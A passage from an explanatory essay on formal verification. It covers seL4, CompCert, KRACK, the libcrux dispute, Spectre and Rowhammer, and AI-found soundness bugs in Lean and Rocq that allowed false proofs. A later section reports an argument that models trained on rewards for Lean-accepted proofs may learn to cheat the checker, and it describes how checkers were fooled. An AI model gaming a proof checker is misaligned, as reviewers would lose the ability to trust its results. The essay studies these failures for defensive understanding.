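2. Since $n \le 1000$, the subtraction $1000 - n$ gives a number from 0 to 1,000 and can't wrap.
3. So $o \le 1000 - n$ is also true in ordinary arithmetic, which means that $o + n \le 1000$.
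4. The last byte the server sends is number $o + n - 1$, which is at most 999.

For the other requirement, a request that lies inside the file satisfies both conditions, so the server accepts it.

This short proof covers all $2^{128}$ possible pairs, because no step depends on which numbers the user sent. Anyone who tried to prove the original check correct would have got stuck at step 3, because a small wrapped sum doesn't imply a small true sum. They would have found the flaw without having to think of an input that triggers it.

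### Invariants and refinement

Real files grow and shrink, so the server must store each file's length and use it in the check. The proof then works only if the stored length is always right. A property that holds every time the program finishes an operation is called an invariant. Showing that the property holds at the start and that each operation preserves it proves that it holds after any sequence of operations. Trying to prove that The DAO's records were right whenever it handed control to another program would have exposed its flaw.

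For a larger system, the specification is usually a simplified model of the whole program. It might describe a set of files and a table of permissions without mentioning memory addresses. To compare the real program with this model, the people writing the proof define a relation $R(a, c)$, which means that the program's state $c$ represents the model's state $a$. The program refines the model if their starting states are related and every step of the program corresponds to a step the model allows:

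$$R(a,c) \text{ and } c \to c' \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{there is an } a' \text{ with } a \to a' \text{ and } R(a',c')$$

A program that refines its specification never reaches what Dullien calls a weird state, so an attacker has no weird machine to program. Refinement also lets people reason about the much simpler model instead of the program, because if every behaviour of the model has some property, every behaviour of the program has the corresponding one.

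### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the hardware. It runs programs, divides memory between them and passes their messages. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A program needs a capability for everything it uses, and the kernel checks that capability on each request. This comes close to Anderson's reference monitor, and with roughly 10,000 lines of code, seL4 is small enough to analyse completely.

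The research group that created seL4 finished the first proof on 29 July 2009. Heiser (2026), who led the kernel's design, puts the effort at 11 person-years in *seL4*, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code, or more than 23 lines of proof per line of code. *seL4 verification*, an unsigned summary of the project, gives about 8,700 lines of code and 20 person-years. The larger effort figure probably includes work on reusable tools, which Heiser leaves out. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

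The proofs form a chain from the security properties to the machine code that the processor runs. The 2009 proof shows that the C code refines the specification. Later proofs show that the specification enforces certain security properties, so the C code has them too. The kernel's developers compile the C code with GCC, an ordinary compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines and probably some bugs. They don't have to trust it, because automatic tools check that the machine code it produced behaves as the C code does in the proof.

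The security theorems concern a policy that lists a system's components and what each may do to the others. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three of them:

- Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than the policy gives it, whatever happens later. Mara needed this kind of assurance before appointing Omar. No method can provide it for every permission system, but seL4's developers proved it for theirs.
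- Integrity means that no component can change data the policy doesn't let it change. If component A may only send messages to component B, the most A can affect outside itself is B's message buffer and whether B is waiting or running.
- Confidentiality means that no component can learn anything about another unless the policy allows it. This theorem requires a more restrictive set-up than the one for integrity.

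Another theorem covers availability. Heiser explains that seL4 never allocates memory on its own. A program that needs the kernel to keep records for it must supply the memory from its own share, so it can't use up other programs' memory.

The first proof also rules out many familiar errors. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, lists buffer overflows and the use of null addresses among them. Mythos Preview found a buffer overflow in FreeBSD and a use of a null address in OpenBSD.

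### Which versions the proofs cover

The proofs apply to particular configurations of seL4 on particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, more recent announcements in its *seL4 News*, and the list of completed proofs in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
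|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved (completed in 2026) | not claimed |
| 64-bit Intel | proved | not claimed | not claimed |

The Intel proof leaves out the fast path, a piece of optimised code that handles the most common messages. On every processor, the proofs cover only versions that run on a single core, although most laptops and phones have several cores. A version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, such as those in cars, received its first complete correctness proof in 2026, for RISC-V.

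June Andronick, one of the leaders of the verification work, warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 isn't necessarily a verified kernel, and that having a verified kernel doesn't necessarily make a system secure. The kernel enforces whatever distribution of capabilities the system's designers give it. A realistic system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single misplaced capability can let an attacker through even if the kernel has no faults. The project therefore built tools that generate the distribution from a simple diagram of components and prove that it matches the diagram.

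### What the proofs assume

Each of these theorems has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the system has this property". Trustworthy Systems lists the assumptions behind the original proofs:

- About 600 lines of assembly code, written directly in processor instructions, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a valid initial state.
- The hardware works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
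- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, such as network cards, don't overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality, information travels only through channels that appear in the model. Trustworthy Systems states openly that this is false, because the model leaves out time.

The last item matters when two programs share a cache. One program's activity changes which data the cache holds, and the other can detect the change by measuring how long its own memory accesses take. Researchers are working on a proof that covers such timing channels, but *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, slides, June 2026) still describes obstacles to it.

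Trustworthy Systems also assumes that the proof checker works, but considers this much less likely to cause trouble than the assumptions about hardware and unverified code. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an attacker won't find a buffer overflow in the verified C code, so it makes more sense to attack the assumptions and anything the theorem doesn't cover.

### An attack on a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 it hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to break into the original version. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the team gained enough access to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

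The helicopter has two main computers. One flies it, and the other communicates with the ground station and runs equipment such as the camera. On the second computer, all the software was originally one large application running on Linux. Under DARPA's HACMS programme, Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They put the whole Linux system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4. This did nothing for security by itself.
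2. They divided the software among several isolated components and allowed only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the ground communications, the cryptography and the mission manager as separate programs, using a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, which they expected to contain vulnerabilities.

The red team then attacked the new version with access to all the code, documentation and external communication. The organisers also gave the team full administrator rights inside the camera's virtual machine, as if it had already broken in. An attacker there could send false camera data to the mission manager, which checked what it received. The team couldn't get out of the virtual machine. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked it. The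 attack compromised some subsystems, but the flight continued normally and the pilot never touched the controls.

The article describes the attackers' position and the outcome, but not which techniques they tried or how long they spent, so it is hard to know how severe the test was. The result is still more informative than the failed break-ins Anderson discussed in 1972, because the integrity theorem had already given a reason to expect the attacks to fail. The test was a search for a mistaken assumption or a carelessly designed channel, and the red team found neither. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited people to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system.

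Neither result proves that the aircraft was secure. Most of its software was unverified, and the engineers relied on an informal argument to infer the safety of the whole vehicle from the kernel's theorems.

### Where people have found bugs in seL4

Red-team exercises last for a limited time, but seL4 has been in use for more than fifteen years. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, since the team completed the proof in 2009, nobody has found a defect in the verified code of the kind the proof excludes. Heiser cites a rule of thumb that ordinary software has one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean 10 to 30 in a program of seL4's size.

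Lack of scrutiny probably doesn't explain why people have found defects in seL4 only outside the proofs. The same community wrote, tested and used the unverified parts of the kernel, and found defects there, including in the multicore version, the start-up code and places where the developers had made wrong assumptions about hardware. The Foundation promotes seL4 and is reporting on its own product, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone who found a counterexample could publish it.

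AI systems are now also used to look for flaws. The Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues behind version 17.0.0, released in 2026. The release fixed flaws in unverified configurations and followed an audit of the unverified code in verified configurations. Some of the changes affect security. The announcement mentions no flaw in verified code, and it doesn't name the AI model or describe how thoroughly anyone searched.

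Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic had collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by running Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%. A tool this capable might have been expected to find mistakes in seL4's verified code if there were many. The seL4 audit partly supports the claim that verified systems will be broken too, since a product containing a verified kernel still had security flaws. It doesn't support the idea that a better tool can find flaws in the verified code itself.

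seL4 has still had less attention than the most popular targets. It runs in some electric cars made by the Chinese company NIO, in an aircraft communication system and in national security systems. Linux and the major browsers run on vastly more machines, so attackers have had more reason to study them.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

Compilers provide more evidence, from a different kind of test. A compiler bug can put a vulnerability into a program whose source code is correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that any program it successfully compiles will behave as its source code does, provided the program does nothing the C language leaves undefined.

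In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. A tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares their output. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the tester can detect a logic error without knowing the correct output, which is usually the difficulty with such errors.

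Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler they tested, where the program is analysed and made faster, except the partly verified CompCert. As quoted by the seL4 Foundation, they spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with their tool, Csmith. As of early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong code. They had earlier found some bugs in CompCert's unverified parts.

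A decade later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the bugs found in CompCert and two extended versions of it. None was in the verified parts. Two were in the rules for interpreting the source code, and a few came from subtle errors in the descriptions of processors. Most were in the last stage, where unverified code expands some operations into several instructions and prints everything as text. The printing code, for example, sometimes put the numbers in the wrong order for a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction. A more serious mistake in copying blocks of memory could produce wrong code on four kinds of processor without warning.

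Some of the errors had done no harm but showed how a valid proof can mislead. Certain operations overwrite registers, the processor's small internal storage cells, and the specification has to list which registers each operation overwrites. The lists were incomplete for three kinds of processor, but CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the unlisted registers. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a developer could still have added a common optimisation, proved the new version correct and released a compiler that produced wrong code, because the proof would have relied on an inaccurate description of the processor.

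People have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would run into such a bug by accident and prove something false without noticing. That reasoning wouldn't apply to someone deliberately looking for a way to get a false proof accepted. The bugs that caused trouble were much more ordinary. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic testing of the unverified stages, and note that academic researchers tend to worry about other parts, where nobody has found any bugs.

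Csmith generated its test programs at random, so six years of processor time is better evidence about accidental errors than about what a determined attacker could find. But the location of the bugs fits the record of seL4, which a different team built with a different proof assistant.

### Why verified programs are small

Linux and other mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, thousands of times more than seL4. Heiser reports that the effort of verification grows with the square of the specification's size. At that rate, a specification ten times as large as seL4's would take a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. Dividing a specification of size $n$ into $k$ equal modules would ideally reduce the effort from $n^2$ to

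$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{n^2}{k},$$

so ten modules would bring it down to 110 person-years. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because specifying how the modules interact adds to the total. Automation may change these figures, but they explain why so few verified systems exist to learn from.

One response is to build systems from parts small enough to verify. LionsOS, a newer operating system built on seL4, has a 569-line Ethernet driver, compared with 4,775 lines for the Linux driver for the same hardware. Heiser expects its developers to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. However, Anjana Rajan, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that every component can behave exactly as proved while the system remains unpredictable.

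The helicopter was a favourable case, because the engineers could protect the flight controls mainly by isolating them from the camera software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the method works less well when security depends on many or large trusted components. Mara's company could use seL4 to keep other programs out of the file server's memory. But the server has to read every file, and the kernel can't check whether the server is sending the salary file to the right person. To be sure of that, somebody would have to specify and verify the server too.

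## Where verified systems have been broken

Researchers have broken several systems whose designers had proved them secure. Like seL4's theorems, these proofs guarantee a security property only if certain assumptions hold. If a proof is valid, an attacker, however capable, can violate the property only if at least one of those assumptions is false for the real system.

The hypotheses for the corrected bounds check in Mara's file server include that the stored file length is right, that the compiler translates the code faithfully, and that memory keeps what the server writes to it. Two other conditions are easy to forget because they don't concern the server. The property has to be what the company wanted, and the proof has to be valid, which usually means that a proof checker worked correctly.

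If accidents were the only danger, the company could estimate how likely each condition is to fail and add up the probabilities to get an upper limit on the chance of a breach. This doesn't work against an attacker, who looks for whichever condition is easiest to break.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017, begins each connection with a handshake that gives a device and the access point a shared key. In 2005, researchers published a proof, done by hand, that the key stays secret and that each side can confirm who the other is. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) broke WPA2 without violating either property.

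Suppose Mara's laptop joins the office network:

1. The laptop and the access point exchange random numbers, and each calculates the same key from them.
2. The access point tells the laptop to start using the key. The laptop installs it, sets its packet counter to the starting value and sends a confirmation.
3. If the confirmation gets lost, the access point repeats its message. The laptop then installs the same key again and resets the counter.

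The laptop encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits, which it calculates from the key and the packet's number. An attacker within radio range could block the confirmation and so make the laptop use the same numbers twice. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two packets, $k$ is the stream used for both and $\oplus$ means combining bit by bit, the encrypted packets are $c_1 = p_1 \oplus k$ and $c_2 = p_2 \oplus k$. Combining them gives

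$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = p_1 \oplus p_2,$$

and the stream has cancelled out. Someone who can guess the contents of one packet can now calculate the other without ever learning the key.

The 2005 theorem was still true after the attack. Its model ended once both sides had agreed on a key, before either installed it, so nobody had proved that a laptop installs each key only once. Manufacturers could fix the flaw by enforcing that rule, without changing the handshake messages.

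Mathematical proofs can also be valid without proving what was intended. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a proof written in Lean. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed checkers built by members of the Lean community, while mathematicians still argued about whether it answered the original question. A proof checker can't settle that argument because it only checks the proof against a formal statement, and someone else has to judge whether that statement matches what people meant.

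### Bugs at the edge of the proof

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay in agreement, for example so that a database survives when one machine fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three such systems with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

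Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. For example, one proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the system used a network protocol that sometimes does. Three bugs were in the specifications. The other two were in the verification tools, one of which could approve an incorrect program if something interrupted it at the wrong moment. Fonseca and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none.

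HACL\* is a library of cryptographic code used in both Firefox and Linux. Its developers write and verify the algorithms in a language called F\* and then translate them into C. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with the library. HACL\* has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified C. The unverified part is little more than 1% of the code and handles such things as the order in which different processors store the bytes of a number. Twice, the developers found mistakes in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, typically on kinds of computer the developers hadn't tested.

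Bhargavan helped to create HACL\*, so the account isn't independent. But it does report mistakes in the specifications, and the bugs it describes clustered at the boundary between verified code and everything outside it, as did those that Fonseca and colleagues found in three systems they hadn't built.

### The dispute over libcrux

Bhargavan, now chief research scientist at Cryspen, which sells verified cryptography, wrote that account during a dispute. On 5 February 2026, the security firm Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's library libcrux and two related libraries. Someone else had reported a sixth in November 2025.

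One of the six resembles the Wi-Fi attack. The library hpke-rs numbers its encrypted messages with a 32-bit counter, which wraps round to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library then reuses numbers with the same key, which can expose messages or let an attacker forge them.

Bhargavan replied on 12 February that not all of libcrux was verified yet, and that the project documented which parts were. One of the recently found bugs was in a fallback routine that Bhargavan had written for certain processors, and another was in an unverified wrapper around HACL\*. Nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

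Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* describes the events very differently. It says that the reply left out four of the six vulnerabilities, including the two worst, and that Cryspen blocked Symbolic Software's account and rejected its fixes, then adopted the same fixes four days later. Bhargavan had asked reviewers to work constructively with Cryspen and to be patient while it investigated.

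Symbolic Software then looked for mistakes in the code that Cryspen described as verified, and reports three. All concern ML-KEM, a standard method of agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers:

- The specification of one function rounds numbers wrongly. To round a division by $N$ to the nearest whole number, a program can add $N/2$ before dividing. Here the specification divides by $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of bits in the compressed value, but adds 1,664, which is the right amount for the neighbouring function. With $d=1$, a compressed zero expands to 832 instead of 0.
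- The specification of encryption adds two polynomials that are in different representations, because it leaves out the step that converts one of them.
- A lemma, a small theorem used to prove a larger one, states that certain 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit. They actually run from 0 to 4,095.

The first claim is slightly exaggerated, though the formula is plainly a mistake. Symbolic Software says that the wrong formula disagrees with the standard on every input at all five values of $d$ that ML-KEM uses. This is true at four of them, but at $d=11$ the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs, and both correctly expand zero to zero.

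In the first two cases, the Rust code that users run was correct and the specification was wrong. Any attempt to prove that they matched should have failed and exposed the difference. According to Symbolic Software, nobody had completed such a proof. The build settings made F\* accept the relevant modules without checking them, and no automated run turned on the checks, yet the project's status table listed the modules as verified.

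Bhargavan's claim about verified code is defensible if "verified" means that a computer has checked the proof, but a customer who read the status table would have understood it differently. Symbolic Software sells security reviews and has reasons to be harsh, but anyone can check the build settings. None of the three mistakes put an error into the running code, so they are weak evidence that attackers can break verified software and better evidence that a customer should find out whether the proof checker has run.

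### When the machine differs from the model

Proofs about software describe an idealised computer, and real computers differ from it in ways that attackers can use. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, so programmers avoid instructions that depend on secret bits. Bhargavan warns that a compiler may undo this precaution, because it can replace the code with a version that gives the same answers but branches on a secret, and so takes longer for some keys than for others.

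In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) studied Sancus and VRASED, two security designs for very small processors. Both had security proofs. Sancus provides enclaves, areas of memory that other software on the same chip can't read. An attacker can interrupt an enclave and measure how soon the processor responds. Some instructions take longer to finish than others, so the delay can reveal what the enclave was doing. Sancus's designers made the processor hide these differences, and proved for a model of the processor that interruptions reveal nothing.

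Bognar and colleagues found places where the real processor didn't behave as the model did, and others where the attacker could do something the model left out. For instance, a device with direct access to memory sometimes has to wait while the enclave uses that memory, so the device's delays reveal when the enclave reads or writes. The proof didn't cover this leak because the attacker in the model had no such device.

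Two weaknesses in ordinary computers affect verified and unverified software alike. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits a way that fast processors save time. When a processor has to wait for the data needed for a check, it guesses the result and keeps working, then discards that work if the guess was wrong. Suppose somebody asks Mara's server for a byte beyond the end of the file. The processor may guess that the request will pass the check and read the byte before it finds out otherwise. The server then refuses the request, as was proved. But the discarded work has changed the contents of the processor's cache, and an attacker who can measure access times may be able to infer the byte.

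Memory cells are packed so closely that reading one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in the next, an effect called Rowhammer. This violates the assumption that memory changes only when something writes to it. Suppose the server has stored the file's length as 1,000 and one bit flips, changing it to 1,049,576. The check the programmer proved correct will now approve requests for about a million bytes that don't belong to the file.

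A proof about the server's code alone could not have exposed Spectre or Rowhammer. A proof can use a model of the machine that includes processor guessing or disturbed memory, but it then depends on that more detailed model being right. For many buyers, the attacker's level of access matters most in practice. Both attacks mostly threaten computers on which the attacker can already run a program or cause a great deal of carefully chosen activity. A stranger who can only send a few requests over the network is much less able to exploit them.

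### A compression library proved by AI agents

lean-zip allows a more direct comparison, because one search covered verified code, unverified code and the software underneath both. It is a version of zlib, a very widely used compression library, and ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct without human help. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened in April 2026 when another AI agent attacked it.

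One of the main theorems covers every piece of data $x$ smaller than a gigabyte ($2^{30}$ bytes) and every compression level $\ell$:

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x, \ell)) = x$$

Anyone who compresses something with lean-zip and then decompresses it gets back exactly what they started with. This is a strong guarantee against lost or damaged data, but it covers only input that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker would send the decompressor something else. The protection against malformed input comes mainly from Lean, whose type system rules out mistakes such as reading beyond the end of an array.

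The blogger who ran the test removed all the theorems and documentation from the code before giving it to a Claude agent, so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including decompression and archive extraction. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on old flaws in zlib, and used several tools that detect memory errors as they happen.

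The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the code written in Lean, but four inputs caused crashes that revealed two bugs.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$, using the extra 24 for its own records. When $n$ was $2^{64} - 1$, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program tried to read a huge amount of data into them. The original bounds check on Mara's server failed in the same way. The Lean bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the blogger last edited the post.

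The second bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which has no theorems. Each archive records the size of its contents, and the code used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. Lean-zip's missing check also made the runtime bug reachable, since the code passed the false size to the runtime. If the agents had specified and verified the archive code too, an attacker probably couldn't have reached either bug through lean-zip.

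The search was short, at about 300 hours of fuzzing (sixteen fuzzers for 19 hours each), compared with six years of processor time in the test of CompCert. Some of those 300 hours went on the unverified archive code. The tools would also have missed a decompressor that silently returned the wrong data, though the theorem rules this out for data that lean-zip itself compressed. But both bugs were in code the proofs didn't cover, and Claude, which hadn't been told that lean-zip was verified, called it one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

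### Proofs of False

We have assumed that the proofs in all these cases were valid. A proof checker is also a program, and an attacker can try to make it accept an invalid proof. The usual way to demonstrate a flaw in a checker is to get it to accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so a checker that accepts one such proof can be made to accept any theorem, including that a faulty program is safe.

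If an honest user could trigger such a flaw in a proof checker by accident, existing theorems may be wrong. If only someone deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted could trigger it, existing work is probably fine, and the danger is to people who accept proofs from strangers or from AI systems trained to get proofs accepted.

In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. People had previously found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, so if each proof used a separate flaw, the search found several years' worth. The number doesn't show whether an honest user would have encountered any of these flaws. In the Rocq forum discussion *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct*, one participant explains that the programs that help people construct proofs don't have to be trusted, because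 the core checks whatever they produce. But the same participant concedes that a user can corrupt Rocq's memory and doesn't know how to prevent it, though nobody writing an honest proof would do that.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel* mentions that people have found similar bugs in Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4, and in many others.

Lean is unusually exposed to deliberate deception because it lets users write metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean is reading a proof. Mathematicians use them to add notation and automation, but a metaprogram can also change what the text of a theorem means or tamper with files on the computer. People who need to check an untrusted proof therefore use a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, exports only the finished proof as a plain data file, and checks that the proof establishes the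 intended theorem.

In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a flaw in the core of Lean's checker with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, released a corrected version on 22 July. According to its *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the checker could exploit the flaw. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a false proof accepted, and the flaw did not affect comparator.

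### A false disproof that passed two checkers

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove or disprove it. Lean accepted the false disproof, and so did Nanoda, a checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey had written independently in another language.

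Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. Skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes much of a later account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The flaw was in how Lean's checker handled data type definitions, which can have parameters that their contents never mention. When one type was nested inside another, the checker built a simplified version of the definition that left out the unused parameter. It never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter, so an expression that made no sense could pass unnoticed and lead to a proof of False.

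An honest user would not have met this flaw, because another part of Lean checks the parameter in a normally written definition and rejects invalid values. Only a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the checker could avoid this check. *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean FRO, 2026) confirms that Comparator didn't help, because the bad definition survived in the exported file.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day, three days after Kumar made the disproof public.

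Nanoda didn't have this flaw in its handling of parameters, but it failed to check the type name in expressions that extract one part of a larger piece of data. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and it was fixed about a week before the report on Lean. Kumar's disproof passed the version from just before the fix, because that version accepted the expression that Lean never examined. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the Nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix for Lean, suggested that both flaws came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

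The developers then reviewed the checker more thoroughly. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists 12 changes to the core. They cover five confirmed flaws that could let a false proof through, including the two already repaired in July. Two of these flaws affected people who used comparator without a second checker. One of the other changes tightens the handling of type names in the kind of expression that had fooled Nanoda.

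### One function with two answers

The flaw that became public in September 2026 was outside the checker's core. Lean can run compiled code to do long calculations inside a proof, which is much faster than working through every step logically. A proof that does this depends on the compiler as well as the checker.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece starting at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition correctly gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to derive a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company had found the problem using GPT-5.6 while trying out a code review method.

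An honest user would be very unlikely to ask for text at such a position. A reader who had Lean list every unproved assumption behind the theorem would also notice the trick, because the list included an extra assumption about compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory error about three hours after the report, but they needed five days to make the two answers agree.

### How much a second checker adds

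De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, but that people who rely on them must keep both up to date. In a presentation that June, Lean FRO (2026) had argued more generally that when independent checkers disagree about a proof, they expose bugs that neither would have revealed alone.

The July case supports this only in part. If two checkers each accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were unrelated, we might expect only one in a million randomly chosen false proofs to pass both. But an attacker who knows a flaw in each checker can try to build one proof that uses both, and Kumar's disproof shows that this is possible even when the flaws are unrelated. The attacker's work is then closer to the sum of the two searches for flaws than to their product.

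Updating the software would have helped, because the newest version of Nanoda on 25 July would have rejected the disproof. But before Nanoda was repaired a few days earlier, the newest versions of both checkers would presumably have accepted it. Updates protect against flaws that somebody has reported, and an attacker who finds one need not report it.

The checkers also have to be written independently. A third one, lean4lean, had the same flaw as Lean because its code for handling these definitions was translated from Lean's, so running it as well would not have helped catch this proof.

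*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, published in September 2026, describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. The bet is on whether a flawed AI-written proof of an apparently important result will pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. The Collatz disproof wouldn't count, because both Claude and the people who examined it could see that it was a cheat.

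Max, who has worked with formal methods for about eight years, expects AI models to cheat the proof checker Lean. AI companies train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained on rewards often learn to cheat. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more flaws and more cheating but thinks people will notice in time. A trick that fools the checker tends to fail when someone checks the proof another way. For example, if you write out the bad definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary text and reload it, Lean reports an error. This argument is weakest for enormous proofs, and Thomas admits that a small trick inside a very large amount of code is a serious worry.

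On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it has 17 million lines of Lean. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof of this kind: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* repeats these questions.

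The first question was easier to answer than for Navier–Stokes, because the proof used a short definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports on the other questions. The code compiled, and the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard assumptions, which rules out the trick with compiled code. Nanoda accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche had stopped without a verdict, which is the safe way for a checker to fail, because it didn't support one of the definitions.

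The following day, the Lean and Mathlib organisations announced that they had full confidence in the proof. In their statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they added that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs offer more than another independent program would, because they address the kind of mistake that both Lean and Nanoda had made in July.

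A verified checker's proof of correctness also depends on assumptions. The verified checker con-leche is built with Lean, so it relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, and people found flaws in both during 2026. Nanoda is written in Rust and has no proof of correctness, but it doesn't depend on Lean's compiler or runtime. To fool both checkers, an attacker would need one flaw in Nanoda and another in the software con-leche relies on, and would have to trigger both flaws with a single data file that neither checker executes.

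## Barriers that do not weaken as attackers improve

An attacker can still try to fool two proof checkers at once, because each may have a flaw. Some defences have no weakness for even a more capable attacker to find. Cryptography is the most widely used defence that comes close to this.

### Trying every key

Suppose Mara's company encrypts the backup copy of the salary file with AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and a random 128-bit key. The rule is that anyone with the key can read the file. An attacker without it can try every possible key, and a machine that made a billion billion guesses a second would need

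$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{13} \text{ years}$$

to try them all, which is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, which hardly helps.

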